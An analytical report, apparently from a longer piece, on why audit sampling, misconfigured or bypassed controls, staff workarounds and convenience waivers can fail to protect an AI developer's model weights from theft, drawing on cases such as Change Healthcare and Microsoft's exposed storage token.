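A sample of 25 is realistic for a SOC 2 report. In an example from Linford & Co, an American firm that performs these examinations, the auditor starts with 25 of 389 employees to test whether they attended security training. According to McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces AICPA figures, an auditor who finds no deviations in 25 items can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the deviation rate is below 11.3 per cent. At 90 per cent confidence, the limit is 8.8 per cent.

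These tables assume a large population. With 400 requests, the auditor can calculate the odds exactly using the hypergeometric distribution, which takes account of the fact that nobody draws the same request twice. If k of the 400 requests led to a copy without proper approval, the probability that a random sample of 25 contains none of them is the number of ways to choose 25 from the 400 − k good requests, divided by the number of ways to choose 25 from all 400:

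P(none found) = C(400 − k, 25) / C(400, 25)

If there is one unapproved copy, the probability that the sample misses it is 375/400, or 93.75 per cent, so the auditor has a 6.25 per cent chance of finding it. If there are four, the probability that the sample misses all of them is (375/400) × (374/399) × (373/398) × (372/397), or about 77 per cent. The next table gives the results for samples of 25 requests and of 59, the largest sample implied by the survey of audit firms.

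| Unapproved copies among 400 requests | Share of requests | Chance that 25 requests include none | Chance that 59 requests include none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 94% | 85% |
| 4 | 1% | 77% | 53% |
| 12 | 3% | 46% | 14% |
| 34 | 8.5% | 10% | 0.3% |

The third row shows the fictional developer, which had 12 late approvals. An auditor who reads 25 of its requests has a 46 per cent chance of seeing no deviation. Two equally careful auditors could therefore examine the same year and only one of them report a problem. Even with 34 unapproved copies, about one sample in ten would contain no deviation. An auditor who finds none can say with 90 per cent confidence only that there were no more than 34 unapproved copies.

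Increasing the sample size improves detection slowly. The auditor would have to read 211 of the 400 requests to rule out four or more unapproved copies with 95 per cent confidence. (The formula gives 299 because it assumes a large population.) If there were only one unapproved copy, they would have to read 380 requests for a 95 per cent chance of finding it, and reading all 400 would take little more work.

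The odds of catching a failure can also be poor for controls that operate rarely. According to Wolf & Company's *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report*, an auditor testing a monthly review of access rights generally checks two to four of the twelve months. If staff skipped the review in one month, the auditor would have a 17 to 33 per cent chance of noticing.

These calculations assume random selection. The audit standards also allow haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without a conscious pattern. Christensen and colleagues noted some evidence that auditors struggle to avoid bias when they select this way. Five of the six firms allowed haphazard selection, and only one of the five said it required a larger sample to compensate.

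Firms differ in what they do when they find a deviation. Linford & Co extends the sample from 25 to 40 after one deviation and to 60 after another, and fails the control if it finds a third. Under this rule, the fictional developer's control would pass at least three times in four. A pass also gives somewhat less confidence, because a control that deviates 10 per cent of the time would pass the extended test about 12 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for a single sample of 25. GAO generally discourages auditors from extending a sample unless they planned for it in advance, and does not let them use its ordinary tables to judge the enlarged sample. One of the surveyed firms typically doesn't extend samples because it expects to find more deviations.

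The PCAOB tells auditors to look more broadly if a deviation is an irregularity rather than a mistake. If the auditor finds one copy made without a second approval, it would make sense to find out where that copy went before reading another 15 requests.

### Why a tolerable rate suits accounts better than weights

Financial auditors can tolerate some deviations because they are estimating the total error in the accounts. In one PCAOB example, an auditor examines 50 of 1,000 items, finds a total overstatement of $3,000, and projects an overstatement of $60,000 for all 1,000. If the company could be wrong by much more than that without misleading investors, the auditor does not need to find every error, because missing a $200 error changes the total by only $200.

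The PCAOB also expects errors in the accounts to occur at a lower rate than deviations from controls, because many deviations cause no errors.

Most unapproved copies of weights may be harmless, but the developer would lose the model if even one went to a thief. A tolerable rate of 5 per cent would allow 20 unapproved copies among 400.

An attacker can also look for the place where a control is weakest, whereas accounting mistakes are not usually aimed at weak controls. Suppose the copying tool at one small site accepts a single approval and staff there have stopped asking for a second. The site handles 10 of the company's 400 requests, so the company-wide deviation rate is 2.5 per cent, well within the usual tolerable rates. A sample of 25 requests would include none from that site about 52 per cent of the time. But an insider who knows about the site would file the request there, where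 the control fails every time.

GAO's guidance on multiple locations partly addresses this problem. Under the guidance, auditors should consider whether local staff can make significant changes to a control, and draw a separate sample from each location if the locations are separate populations. An auditor who treated the small site as its own population could read all 10 requests. But they would first have to realise that the site might differ from the others, and a company-wide policy gives them no reason to think so.

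When requests are selected at random, an attacker cannot know beforehand which ones the auditor will read. But a thief who has taken over two approvers' accounts can produce a request with two apparently valid approvals, and the auditor could select that request and still pass it.

### Copies that are not on the list

Every unapproved copy discussed so far was on the list of requests, so the auditor had some chance of selecting it. But if an engineer copies the weights with an ordinary file command and doesn't file a request, the copy won't be on that list, and the auditor can't select it even by reading all 400 requests.

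The AICPA's 1992 guide distinguishes the population from its "physical representation", the list or drawer of papers from which the auditor draws the sample. If an auditor wants to know about all the payment vouchers a company issued in a year but samples from a filing cabinet, their conclusion applies only to the vouchers in the cabinet. For the two-approval rule, the population that matters is every copy anyone made of the weights, but the 400 requests cover only the copies that someone asked for.

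According to the standards, more careful reading cannot solve this. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who asks customers to confirm the debts in a company's books, and so does not learn about debts the company never recorded. It classes this as nonsampling risk, the risk that an auditor reaches a wrong conclusion for some reason other than the size or luck of the sample. The confidence level does not include this risk, so an auditor can have 95 per cent confidence in a statement about the 400 requests without having any basis for a statement about other copies.

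If a request is on the list but its approval record is missing, both the PCAOB and GAO would ordinarily have the auditor count it as a deviation unless another procedure can replace the missing evidence. Keeping a copy off the list therefore hides it better than deleting its approval record afterwards.

To find what is missing from a list, the auditor has to start from a different source. GAO's example is a company that may have left some sales out of its books. The auditor selects shipments from the shipping log and checks whether each one appears in recorded revenue. Selecting recorded sales and looking for matching shipments would test only whether those sales were real.

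The storage system's log records who read which weight files. An auditor could take every large read of those files and look for the matching request. If the log contains 403 copies and the developer has 400 requests, three copies need explaining. Some may be transfers that failed and restarted, so someone has to investigate each mismatch, and the test's reliability depends on how well they do that.

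This reconciliation also depends on the log being reasonably complete. GAO uses a shipping log that the auditor believes meets this condition, and an auditor examining a developer would need grounds to believe the same of the developer's log. An administrator who can both copy the weights and edit the log could delete the record of the copying. The log also covers only storage systems that the developer knows hold weights, so it would not show someone reading an unregistered copy on a research server.

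Network logs provide a second comparison because they record data leaving the premises, wherever it was stored. But a transfer to a rented machine can look much like a transfer to a new data centre unless somebody checks the destination. A thief can also send the file in small pieces over several weeks. Carrying it out on a storage device leaves no trace in the network log.

### Testing every record, the risky ones or an unexpected day

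Auditors can test every item, select specific items, or take a sample, according to *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* from the FRC, Britain's audit regulator.

According to the AICPA's 1992 guide, many audits examined every transaction until American companies grew rapidly at the start of the twentieth century. Computers have made this practical again for some tests, and AICPA's *Characteristics of Audit Sampling* (2017) notes that an auditor who uses software to test a whole population isn't sampling. A short program could check that two different people, both authorised approvers that day, had approved each of the 400 requests before the copy began, and it would find all 12 late approvals.

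The PCAOB's own justification for sampling supports checking the dates on all 400 electronic records. Auditors may accept some uncertainty if the cost and time of examining all the data justify it, given the harm that a wrong conclusion could do. Otherwise, they must examine everything. Checking them all would take little time or money, and a wrong conclusion could contribute to the loss of the model, so it is hard to see why an auditor would check only 25.

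A program can only compare what the records contain, so it cannot detect whether an approver looked at the destination. It would also accept approvals from stolen accounts unless it was set up to compare login locations or working hours. The PCAOB warns that an auditor may test every item and still miss a serious problem by using the wrong test.

Selecting requests by risk makes better use of an auditor's attention. The auditor could read every request that was filed at night, named a new destination or came from an employee about to leave. The AICPA's 2017 chapter describes a similar approach, in which the auditor tests all the items with an unusual characteristic and treats the rest separately. GAO says it is incorrect to project results from items selected this way to the untested items, so finding no problems in 40 high-risk requests does not support a statistical conclusion about the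 other 360.

An auditor can combine the two approaches by reading all 40 high-risk requests and a random 25 of the others. This works well if the thief's request looks unusual, but the chance of finding an ordinary-looking one is 25 in 360, or about 7 per cent, which is hardly better than before. An insider may know which features attract attention, and can file the request during normal working hours for a destination that the developer already uses.

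Some controls leave no records for an auditor to reconcile or feed into a program. One example is guards checking the badge of everyone who enters the data centre. The AICPA's 1992 guide discusses a similar problem with the collection of bridge tolls, and suggests that the auditor choose a sample of days and locations and go to watch. The visits need to be unannounced, since people tend to follow the rules when they expect an auditor.

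The same arithmetic applies to visits as to requests. If guards skip the check on 5 per cent of shifts, an auditor needs 59 random visits for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a skipped check at least once. Few auditors would make that many. Staff also hear about the audit after the first visit, and an insider can wait until the auditor has left.

### What a sample is good for

An accountant could fairly object that much of this criticism judges sampling by a purpose it was not designed for. The PCAOB says such samples are intended to give the auditor a basis for concluding whether people are applying the control as prescribed, which concerns the reliability of a process. To look for a particular intrusion, investigators use other methods, such as tracing the use of a stolen account.

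Small samples are good at finding unreliable processes. If staff ignored the two-approval rule a third of the time, the chance that all 25 sampled requests would look fine is at most (2/3)^25, or about 1 in 25,000. If they ignored it one time in five, the chance would still be less than half of one per cent. A developer whose staff often ignore the rule is therefore very unlikely to pass an honest test of 25 requests, provided that ignoring the rule leaves a mark in the records.

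A reliable approval process also helps the developer detect unauthorized copies. If every legitimate copy has both approvals, a copy without them stands out and the developer can act on it the same day, whereas it would go unnoticed if 80 of 400 copies already lacked a second approval. The AICPA adds that auditors base their conclusions on many related tests, and that nobody expects one sample to be sufficient by itself.

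This defence seems right about the purpose of the test. It also means that "no deviations found" is not evidence that no one stole the weights, and a customer or regulator who reads it that way expects more from the sample than the accountant promised. The AICPA's 2017 chapter itself cautions that sampling may not apply to analyses of how effective security and access controls are.

After software has checked the dates and names on all 400 requests, the auditor can still go through the sample of 25 with the approvers and ask what they checked. These conversations take time and no program can replace them, so the old reason for sampling, that examining every request takes too much work, still applies here.

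## Controls that are misconfigured or bypassed

A thief can avoid the two-approval rule if there is another way to reach the weights. RAND lists three such routes in its category of attacks that bypass the main security system altogether, and describes them all as paths that are not at the front of the security team's mind. The developer may have configured a control wrongly, or written a policy and never put it into effect. It may guard extra copies of the weights less closely than the main copy. Or its systems may accept a second, weaker way of logging in, such as the procedure for forgotten passwords.

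RAND judged that searching for weak logins takes a good deal of time but exploiting one is then fairly easy. The experts it consulted disagreed relatively little about how feasible these attacks are, but their views on physical break-ins and bribery varied widely.

Misconfiguration and bypass call for different audit work. A misconfigured control is set up so that it does not work, or works only in some places, and an auditor can find the fault by examining the control closely enough. A bypass is a route to the weights that does not pass through the control. The control itself may work perfectly, so an auditor could examine it closely and still not discover the other route.

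### A login rule that missed one server

The simplest misconfiguration is a control that nobody has switched on. The fictional developer could buy a copying tool that can require two approvals but leave it in trial mode, where it records a missing approval and makes the copy anyway. An auditor who read the policy and saw the tool on the server would find nothing wrong, but one test request with an approval missing would expose the problem. RAND cites attacks in 2017 on nearly 23,000 databases running MongoDB, a common database program, that had no password because of a frequent configuration mistake.

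Auditors are less likely to notice a gap in a control that covers most systems, because it will probably be working on any one system they check. Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth Group company that processes American medical claims, had such a gap. On 12 February 2024, criminals used stolen login details to enter a remote desktop portal that lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. They moved through the network, took data and launched ransomware nine days after they got in, according to *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (Witty, 2024), the chief executive's statement to the Senate Finance Committee. *Senate passes healthcare cybersecurity bill after 190 million impacted by Change Healthcare* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attack exposed the health information of 190 million people and that the bill would make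 health companies adopt minimum standards such as multifactor authentication.

UnitedHealth had a policy requiring multi-factor authentication on internet-facing systems, but the Change Healthcare server that attackers used lacked it. In *Responses to Questions for the Record for Andrew Witty*, the company explained that it had acquired the old server with Change Healthcare in late 2022 and was still bringing it up to the group's standards more than a year later. A lack of resources does not obviously explain the gap, since the company reported that its security programme had over 1,300 people and a budget of about $300 million a year.

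UnitedHealth Group stated that some of Change Healthcare's systems were certified under HITRUST, a framework for protecting sensitive data, and that both outside and internal assessors regularly reviewed the two companies. The senators had asked which firms carried out the HITRUST audits and whether the audits had identified the missing multifactor authentication. UnitedHealth answered neither question. In October 2024 the committee's chairman, Wyden (2024), asked more directly whether any auditor had reviewed the server before the attack.

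That question matters because the possible answers point to different failures. The server may have been outside the scope of every audit, it may have been in scope but the auditors tested other servers, or the auditors may have reported the gap and the company had not yet closed it. In a letter to regulators, the Senate Finance Committee (2024) raised a fourth possibility, that the gap was an approved exception and not an oversight. Witty had told a House committee that older systems might rely on other controls as "a compensatory factor".

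An AI developer that buys a start-up or moves into a new data centre also takes over systems that someone else configured. Suppose it then has 40 servers that staff can log in to from outside, and 39 of them require a second proof of identity. It could truthfully report 97.5 per cent coverage, but a thief with a stolen password could still log in through the fortieth. The risk rises as the company grows and adds servers. If each server independently has a 2 per cent chance of being misconfigured, the chance that at least one of the 40 is misconfigured is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55 per cent.

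### A link that opened a whole storage account

Overly broad permissions are a different kind of mistake, because the control operates but allows access it should block. Microsoft's AI research division published image-recognition models on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and told readers to download them through a link to the company's cloud storage. The link contained an access token, a string of characters that grants certain rights to whoever holds it. The token should have let people only read the published models, but it gave them full control of the entire storage account, which also held 38 terabytes of private data.

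In June 2023, the security company Wiz found a link that gave access to internal Microsoft data. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* described backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Anyone with the link could also have deleted or overwritten files. The models were in a format that can run code when loaded, so an attacker could have planted malicious code in them for other researchers to download.

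Microsoft (2023) said that the incident exposed no customer data and that the storage product had no flaw. That seems fair, and it makes the case more useful to an auditor. The token feature lets the user restrict which files a link opens, what the holder can do with them, which networks the link works from, and how long it lasts. Microsoft recommends one hour or less. The control therefore existed and could have limited access, but an employee had set it to allow nearly everything until 2051.

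An audit of the account's settings could easily have missed this. The account was set to private, and Wiz pointed out that it would still have looked private on inspection. Users create this type of token on their own computers, so the cloud service has no list of tokens for an administrator to check. An auditor who asked for a list of everyone with access to the account would not have learned that anybody on the internet with the link also had access. Usage logs can reveal a token only once somebody uses it, and the customer has to turn on logging for each account and pay extra for it.

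Microsoft regularly scanned its public code for exposed secrets, and the scanner had detected this link, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive. Microsoft has since fixed the cause. An auditor who had tested the scanner by planting a dangerous link might have seen it raise a warning and concluded that the control was effective.

Neither company reported that the account held secret model weights. But RAND says the weights of leading models take up terabytes, so an account with 38 terabytes of private files could have held several copies of such a model, all accessible through one link.

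### Settings that change and alarms that reach nobody

A system's settings tend to move away from the ones its owner approved, a process known as configuration drift. For example, an engineer may open a network connection to repair a fault and forget to close it, a software upgrade may restore a factory setting, or a team short of time may give administrator rights to a new program and plan to reduce them later. Such changes can weaken the protection of the weights without anyone deciding to weaken it.

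Microsoft's link shows how quickly an audit finding can become outdated. The original token was due to expire on 5 October 2021, so an auditor who found the link in September could have correctly reported that it was due to stop working within weeks. On 6 October someone extended the token by 30 years, and the link stayed open for another 20 months. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate conclusion about such a company may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks", because the models, the surrounding software and the way people use them keep changing.

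Monitoring is meant to compensate for some failures in other controls, but it can also be misconfigured. In November 2026, four American states settled with the medical transcription companies of the Perry Johnson group over a 2023 hack that exposed the data of more than 13 million people. Smalley (2026) reports in *Medical services company settles with 4 states over 2023 hack* that the New York attorney general's office found the company's software had detected and recorded the intruder's movements, but was allegedly so poorly configured that it did not flag them to the security team. The theft went on for two months, and the company allegedly found out only when the hackers told it.

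An auditor who checked the company's monitoring software and logs would have found the software running and the logs accurate. But the logged information didn't reach anyone who could act on it. An unannounced drill would have tested whether it did.

A developer has much less than two months to respond. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief can copy a 2-terabyte file in about four and a half hours, so an alert left unread over a weekend would come too late.

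### How common misconfiguration is

Some of the few direct measurements of misconfiguration come from firewalls, which filter traffic between networks according to a list of rules. *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2010) looked for 36 kinds of error in 84 sets of rules that companies had used between 2003 and 2005. More than 60 per cent of the firewalls had a rule that let some source send any kind of traffic to any destination. Forty-two per cent let outside traffic reach Microsoft file-sharing services, a path that several internet worms had taken.

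Wool also found that more complicated firewalls had more errors. For one of the two brands in the study, the complexity score is the number of rules multiplied by the number of network connections, plus the number of addresses and groups that the rules refer to. The other brand has a comparable score based on the length of its configuration file. Across both, the number of kinds of error was roughly:

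errors = 8 × log₁₀(complexity) − 10

A firewall with a score of 1,000 would have about 14 of the 36 kinds of error, and one with a score of 10,000 would have about 22. Newer software versions made no significant difference. Wool advised putting a new part of the network behind its own small firewall instead of adding more rules to the main one. This would suit model weights well, because a server that needs to connect to only a few others can have few enough rules for an auditor to read them all.

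The sample was small and came from companies that had bought software for checking their firewalls, so Wool cautioned that it might over-represent bad cases. The newest comparable figures have a similar weakness. FireMon, which sells software for managing firewall rules, reported in July 2025 that 60 per cent of firewalls failed checks it rated highly severe, and that 62.6 per cent of rules had no owner or no documentation. Security MEA's *FireMon Reveals 58% of Firewalls Fail High Severity Compliance Checks* covered a later analysis, based on 9.2 million checks. FireMon and Wool counted different things, so their similar numbers do not show that firewalls have stayed equally bad for 20 years. But serious errors have clearly not become rare among companies that use such tools. Rules without an owner are also particularly troublesome in an audit, because the auditor has nobody to ask whether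 the company still needs them.

Excess permissions appear to be common in cloud software as well. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) found that 47.7 per cent of 789 real applications built from small programs that a cloud provider runs on demand had permissions they did not need. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) classified 2,613 questions that programmers had posted about Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The largest group, at 23.8 per cent, concerned access and privileges. That figure indicates what people find difficult to set up, not the share of systems that are faulty.

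*Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of servers that connect AI models to outside tools and data, reports a lower figure. After correction for false alarms, 6.8 per cent of the servers were exposed without any login. The usual causes were three lines of configuration that current templates make the easiest choice, including one that explicitly turns authentication off. For another type of flaw, which lets an attacker run commands on the server, the scanner's raw output had overstated the problem sixfold. Readers would be wise to discount any percentage that comes straight from a scanner until someone has checked a sample of its findings by hand.

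The most relevant evidence for a well-run AI developer comes from NSA and CISA (2023), the American signals intelligence agency and the civilian cyber defence agency. They listed the ten misconfigurations that their teams found most often in large networks during test attacks, inspections and incident response. CISA's assessors alone had examined more than 1,000 network segments. The list is unranked and gives no percentages. It includes unchanged factory settings, accounts that mix ordinary and administrator rights, too little monitoring inside the network, and weak or misconfigured multifactor authentication. The agencies found these weaknesses in many large organisations, "including those with mature cyber postures". Many of the assessments concerned Windows networks, whereas AI training clusters generally run Linux, so the details would differ, but people can make most of these mistakes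 on any system.

None of these studies measured the systems that hold model weights. They do suggest that a large developer is likely to have some misconfigured controls, so outsiders should want to know how it looks for them.

### Older logins and forgotten copies

The Change Healthcare portal was an old system with weak protection, and many organisations keep such systems running alongside well-protected new ones. RAND cites the software company Citrix, which attackers entered by trying common passwords through an older email interface. Such interfaces may still accept a password alone after a company tightens its main login page. Companies can also overlook interfaces for technical staff. Hundreds of organisations, including the carmaker Tesla, had left the administration page of their Kubernetes systems open to the internet without a password. Emergency access, which lets someone skip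 the normal approvals, is another way around the main controls.

Extra copies are a particular problem for AI developers because training produces them automatically. A training run can last for months, and the software regularly saves the weights as a checkpoint so that a crash does not destroy all the work. A 90-day run that saves one every six hours produces 360 checkpoints. If a clean-up program deletes 99 per cent of them, three or four remain. Early checkpoints may be of little use to a thief, but those from the last days of the run could be nearly as capable as the finished model and may lack the safety training that comes afterwards.

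RAND lists leftover checkpoints, and copies that a researcher meant to keep only briefly, among the copies of model weights that nobody knows about. Other copies are deliberate, such as backups or a research team's local copies, but the security team either does not know about them or has not invested in protecting them. Other industries have lost data this way. Attackers obtained Uber's user data from database backups in a less secure, non-production environment. Thieves stole a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee had records on 17.5 million people.

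The fictional developer's two-approval rule doesn't cover checkpoints, because the training software writes them directly to storage without a request. Last spring's final checkpoint could be on a research server where 300 people can read it, and it would not appear among the 400 requests.

### Why staff work around controls

Employees create some of these routes themselves, usually to get their work done. If the approvers are asleep and a researcher needs the model on another cluster by morning, the researcher might use their legitimate access to load the weights and save them there with a few lines of code. They may delete the copy the next day or forget to.

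*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) offers an explanation for such behaviour, based on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies. The employees weighed the burden of a security rule, mainly time and effort, against the benefit they saw for themselves and the company. The researchers concluded that each person will tolerate only a limited amount of this burden, and compared that limit to a budget. Once employees have used it up, they follow further rules only if this is easy or if someone makes them. All the company's security rules draw on the same budget, so an extra approval for copying weights could lead a tired engineer to save effort elsewhere, for instance by sharing a password. The 17 interviews make this mechanism plausible but are too few to measure how often it operates.

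The extent to which staff bypass controls is better documented in hospitals. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) examined a control that requires nurses to scan the patient's wristband and the medicine before giving a dose. It identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 causes, such as unreadable wristbands, failing batteries and lost wireless connections. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on carts and door frames and scanned those instead. Nurses overrode the system's warnings for 10.3 per cent of the medicines they recorded.

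A scan of a barcode on a door frame looks the same in the records as a scan of one on the patient's wrist. Approvals in the copying tool's log would also look normal if one approver regularly left their session open for a colleague to approve requests.

*Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, a later study by Koppel and other colleagues (2015), drew on interviews with and observations of hundreds of medical workers. Some had put polystyrene cups over the sensors that log users out when they walk away. The researchers argued that discovering such habits requires watching people work and talking to them, as well as reading the organisation's computer rules.

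Medical staff have stronger reasons to break a security rule than AI researchers do, since a delay could harm a patient. However, AI researchers can code their own workarounds, and their employers are racing to release models. It is hard to say which group is more likely to bypass controls. An auditor can still treat complaints about a slow approval process as a sign that someone may have found a way around it.

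### Which tests would notice

For each kind of failure, the table lists a common audit test that the developer would still pass and one that should reveal the problem.

| Failure | Test that would still pass | Test that would catch it | Consequence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control never enforced | Reading the policy and seeing the tool on the server | Attempting something the control should block, such as a copy with one approval | Anyone who can use the tool can copy the weights alone |
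| Enforced on only some systems | Trying the control on one server | Reading the settings of every server that a network scan finds | A stolen password works on the server without the control |
| Permissions too broad | Checking that everyone on the access list has authorisation | Comparing what each account and token can do with what its user needs | One stolen login or link opens the whole store |
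| Changed after the audit | Any test before the change | Comparing current settings with the approved ones, and reading a complete change log | The audit report describes protection that no longer exists |
| Alerts without a response | Confirming that the software runs and keeps logs | Staging an unannounced transfer of dummy data and timing the response | The thief finishes copying before anyone acts |
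| Older login path | Testing the main login page | Searching from outside for every service that accepts a login, and trying each one | An intruder avoids the second proof of identity |
| Forgotten copy | Reading all 400 copy requests | Searching all storage for files that could be weights | A thief takes a checkpoint from a weakly protected server |
| Staff workaround | Inspecting approvals in the log | Watching staff, interviewing them in confidence, and comparing storage logs with requests | Unknown copies exist, or one person gives both approvals |

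Several of the tests that catch failures start by examining the network or storage rather than the developer's description of its controls. These tests take more technical skill than checking documents and require wider access, which a developer may be reluctant to give outsiders. The developer can run most of the tests itself and have the auditor check the method and repeat some of them.

### Enforcing the settings in code

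A more lasting fix is to make wrong settings hard to create. The developer can write its rules as code that applies the same configuration to every server and rejects changes that would break the rules. For example, a rule might forbid any storage account that holds weights from issuing shareable links. Wiz recommended disabling the type of token that Microsoft's researchers had used, or replacing it with one that expires after at most seven days. With a seven-day limit, the link from July 2020 would have stopped working that month.

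Safer defaults also protect people who never think about the setting. *Same Name, Different Server* recommends that software for building the servers it studies accept connections only from the same machine unless the user chooses otherwise. NSA and CISA urge manufacturers to eliminate default passwords and turn on multifactor authentication by default.

Code can only enforce a rule on the systems it manages, and the new owner of Change Healthcare had not yet brought the old server up to standard. Anyone who can edit the code can remove the rule from every server at once, so changes to the code need at least as much protection as the weights. If the rule slows ordinary work, some researchers will look for a machine where it does not apply.

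### Comparing settings with an approved version

The developer can catch drift by storing an approved configuration, often called a baseline, for each kind of server and having software report any difference. This would find the connection that an engineer opened on Saturday and a copying tool in trial mode. The software can check every server, so the auditor does not need a sample.

The comparison cannot show that the approved version was secure. If the rule allowing all traffic was already in the firewall when the developer recorded its baseline, the software will not flag it. The comparison also covers only what appears in the settings, so it would have missed the token in the Microsoft case, which the service kept no record of. A developer that changes its systems every day will have many legitimate differences to review. An engineer who has accepted 50 harmless ones may accept a mistake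 without reading it, and the mistake then becomes part of the baseline.

### Keeping an inventory of weight copies

Neither method helps with a copy on a server that nobody associates with weights. To track such copies, the developer needs an inventory of every copy's location, owner, purpose and planned deletion date. Staff who are asked to declare their copies will miss the ones they have forgotten, so the developer should also search its storage for large files in model formats.

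The inventory makes it possible to check for missing checkpoints. If the training software saved 360 checkpoints, the deletion log records 355 deletions and the inventory lists three, then two are missing and someone has to find them. Like comparing copies with requests, this check depends on complete logs.

Searches for copies of model weights can miss some of them. Software can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents, but any change to the contents changes the fingerprint. A checkpoint from an hour earlier has a different one, and so does a version that engineers have compressed to run more cheaply. A search by size and format would find many of these but could miss a file that someone has split or encrypted, and it cannot find files on a disconnected disk. The inventory will be more reliable if the developer allows weights in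 fewer places, which is one practical argument for RAND's advice to keep them in a small number of central locations.

### Watching continuously

Brundage and colleagues want audits of AI developers to rely less on a fixed report. They propose periodic in-depth examinations of things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after a major release or incident, and continuous automated monitoring for fast changes such as configuration drift. Each finding would include the assumptions it depends on and would lapse automatically when they no longer hold. A finding on the two-approval rule might depend on a particular version of the copying tool and a list of 12 approvers. If the developer changed the tool or added a thirteenth approver, anyone relying on the finding would learn that it needed to be checked again.

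Continuous monitoring suits the risk better than an annual report, provided that people can keep up with the results. If a scanner reports a flaw six times as often as it occurs, it produces about five false warnings for each real one, and staff who have dismissed the first five may well dismiss the sixth. At Microsoft, a dangerous link stayed open after a correct warning about it was dismissed. A developer that tunes the software to produce fewer warnings will miss more real problems. The developer also decides which systems to connect, so an auditor who receives a live feed still has to find out which systems are missing from it.

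Checks described as "continuous" can run only once a day, which would give an administrator who switches off the approval rule between two checks time to copy the 2-terabyte file five times. To close this gap, the developer needs an immediate alert for any change to the rule, sent to someone other than the administrators who can make the change.

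## Exceptions approved for convenience

Most of the weaknesses described so far were mistakes, or shortcuts that staff took without approval. An exception, also called a waiver, is a departure from a control that someone in the organisation has approved. The Senate Finance Committee raised the possibility that the server at Change Healthcare was unprotected because of an exception. Exceptions are awkward for auditors because the developer's own rules allow them.

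Suppose the fictional developer opens a data centre eight time zones away. The usual approvers are asleep when the six engineers there need to install a model, so the head of infrastructure signs a waiver. It allows models to be copied to the new site with one approval instead of two, and engineers can approve their own requests. Over the next year, 20 of the company's 400 copy requests fall under this waiver.

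### From request to renewal

A request for an exception should name the control, the people and systems it affects, the reason, and how long the need will last. For example, engineers who need help only during a site's opening month might ask for a waiver covering all copies of model weights to that site, so that they won't have to ask again.

Someone then has to assess the risk. Under the waiver, an intruder who stole one of these six engineers' logins could order a copy and approve it. That risk exists even if the company trusts the engineers, as it probably does.

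The head of infrastructure approves the waiver and also benefits from it, because they have to open the site on time. Someone who is responsible for the security of the weights and has no stake in the deadline would be a better judge.

Exemption requests from senior staff are harder to refuse. An executive who finds a hardware security key inconvenient while travelling may ask someone several ranks below for an exemption. But RAND's SL3 list requires a senior executive to approve every copy of the weights, which makes that executive's login especially useful to a thief. At SL4, RAND recommends giving the security team "unreasonable" power to resist compromises that would please leadership, developers or users.

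Approvers often ask for a compensating control, which is a substitute measure meant to cover the risk that the waiver leaves. For example, a security analyst might review every single-approval copy the next morning. Even if the analyst never missed a review, a thief could finish copying the weights overnight. A better substitute would act before the copy leaves, for example by making the tool refuse any destination except the new data centre. Someone also has to test the substitute, because the reviews may stop if the analyst changes jobs.

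Every exception needs an end date, and the copying tool should automatically restore the normal rule on that date. For example, RAND's SL1 list calls for staff to install software updates within two weeks, but allows a month if an update is difficult or risky. After a month, a missing update is a deviation whatever the reason.

Renewing an exception should require a new justification. By the autumn the new site may have its own approvers, which would remove the reason for the waiver, but a manager facing a list of 30 renewals may accept them all. The average number of open exceptions equals the number approved per month multiplied by the average number of months each one lasts. A developer that approves four a month for three months each has about 12 open at a time. If routine renewals stretch the average to two years, it has 96, even though it approves new ones at the same rate.

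### How waived copies vanish from the deviation rate

Because an auditor tests a control as the developer has written it, the result for the 400 requests depends on a few words.

| Wording of the control | Requests that comply | Deviations | Copies with no second approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Copies need two approvals" | 380 | 20 (5%) | 20 (5%) |
| "Copies need two approvals unless an exception is approved" | 400 | 0 | 20 (5%) |

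With the second wording, every waived copy counts as the control working, so a larger sample would not help. A random sample of 25 requests has a 73 per cent chance of including at least one of the 20 waived requests, but the auditor would look up the waiver, find a valid signature and record that the request complied. The deviation rate would still be zero if the auditor read all 400 requests, or if the waiver had covered 200 requests instead of 20.

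The auditor's testing is correct, and any objection belongs in the evaluation of design. If the objective is that no one acting alone can take a copy of the weights, a rule that allows open-ended exceptions does not meet it. Approving exceptions is also a control, but its population is the one waiver rather than the 20 copies. An auditor who tests whether an authorised manager signed the waiver will find that one did.

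A customer who read "no deviations" in the audit report would suspect exceptions only if they noticed the word "unless". Developers usually keep waivers internal, even when they openly state which classes of attacker their security standard leaves out. The auditor could largely fix this by reporting three numbers, which in this case are 380 copies with two approvals, 20 under a waiver and no deviations.

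### The signing key that Microsoft stopped replacing

Online email systems accept digital tokens as proof that a user has logged in. The provider signs each token with a secret key, and anyone who has the key can forge tokens. In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to enter the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. These figures come from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of US officials and private experts.

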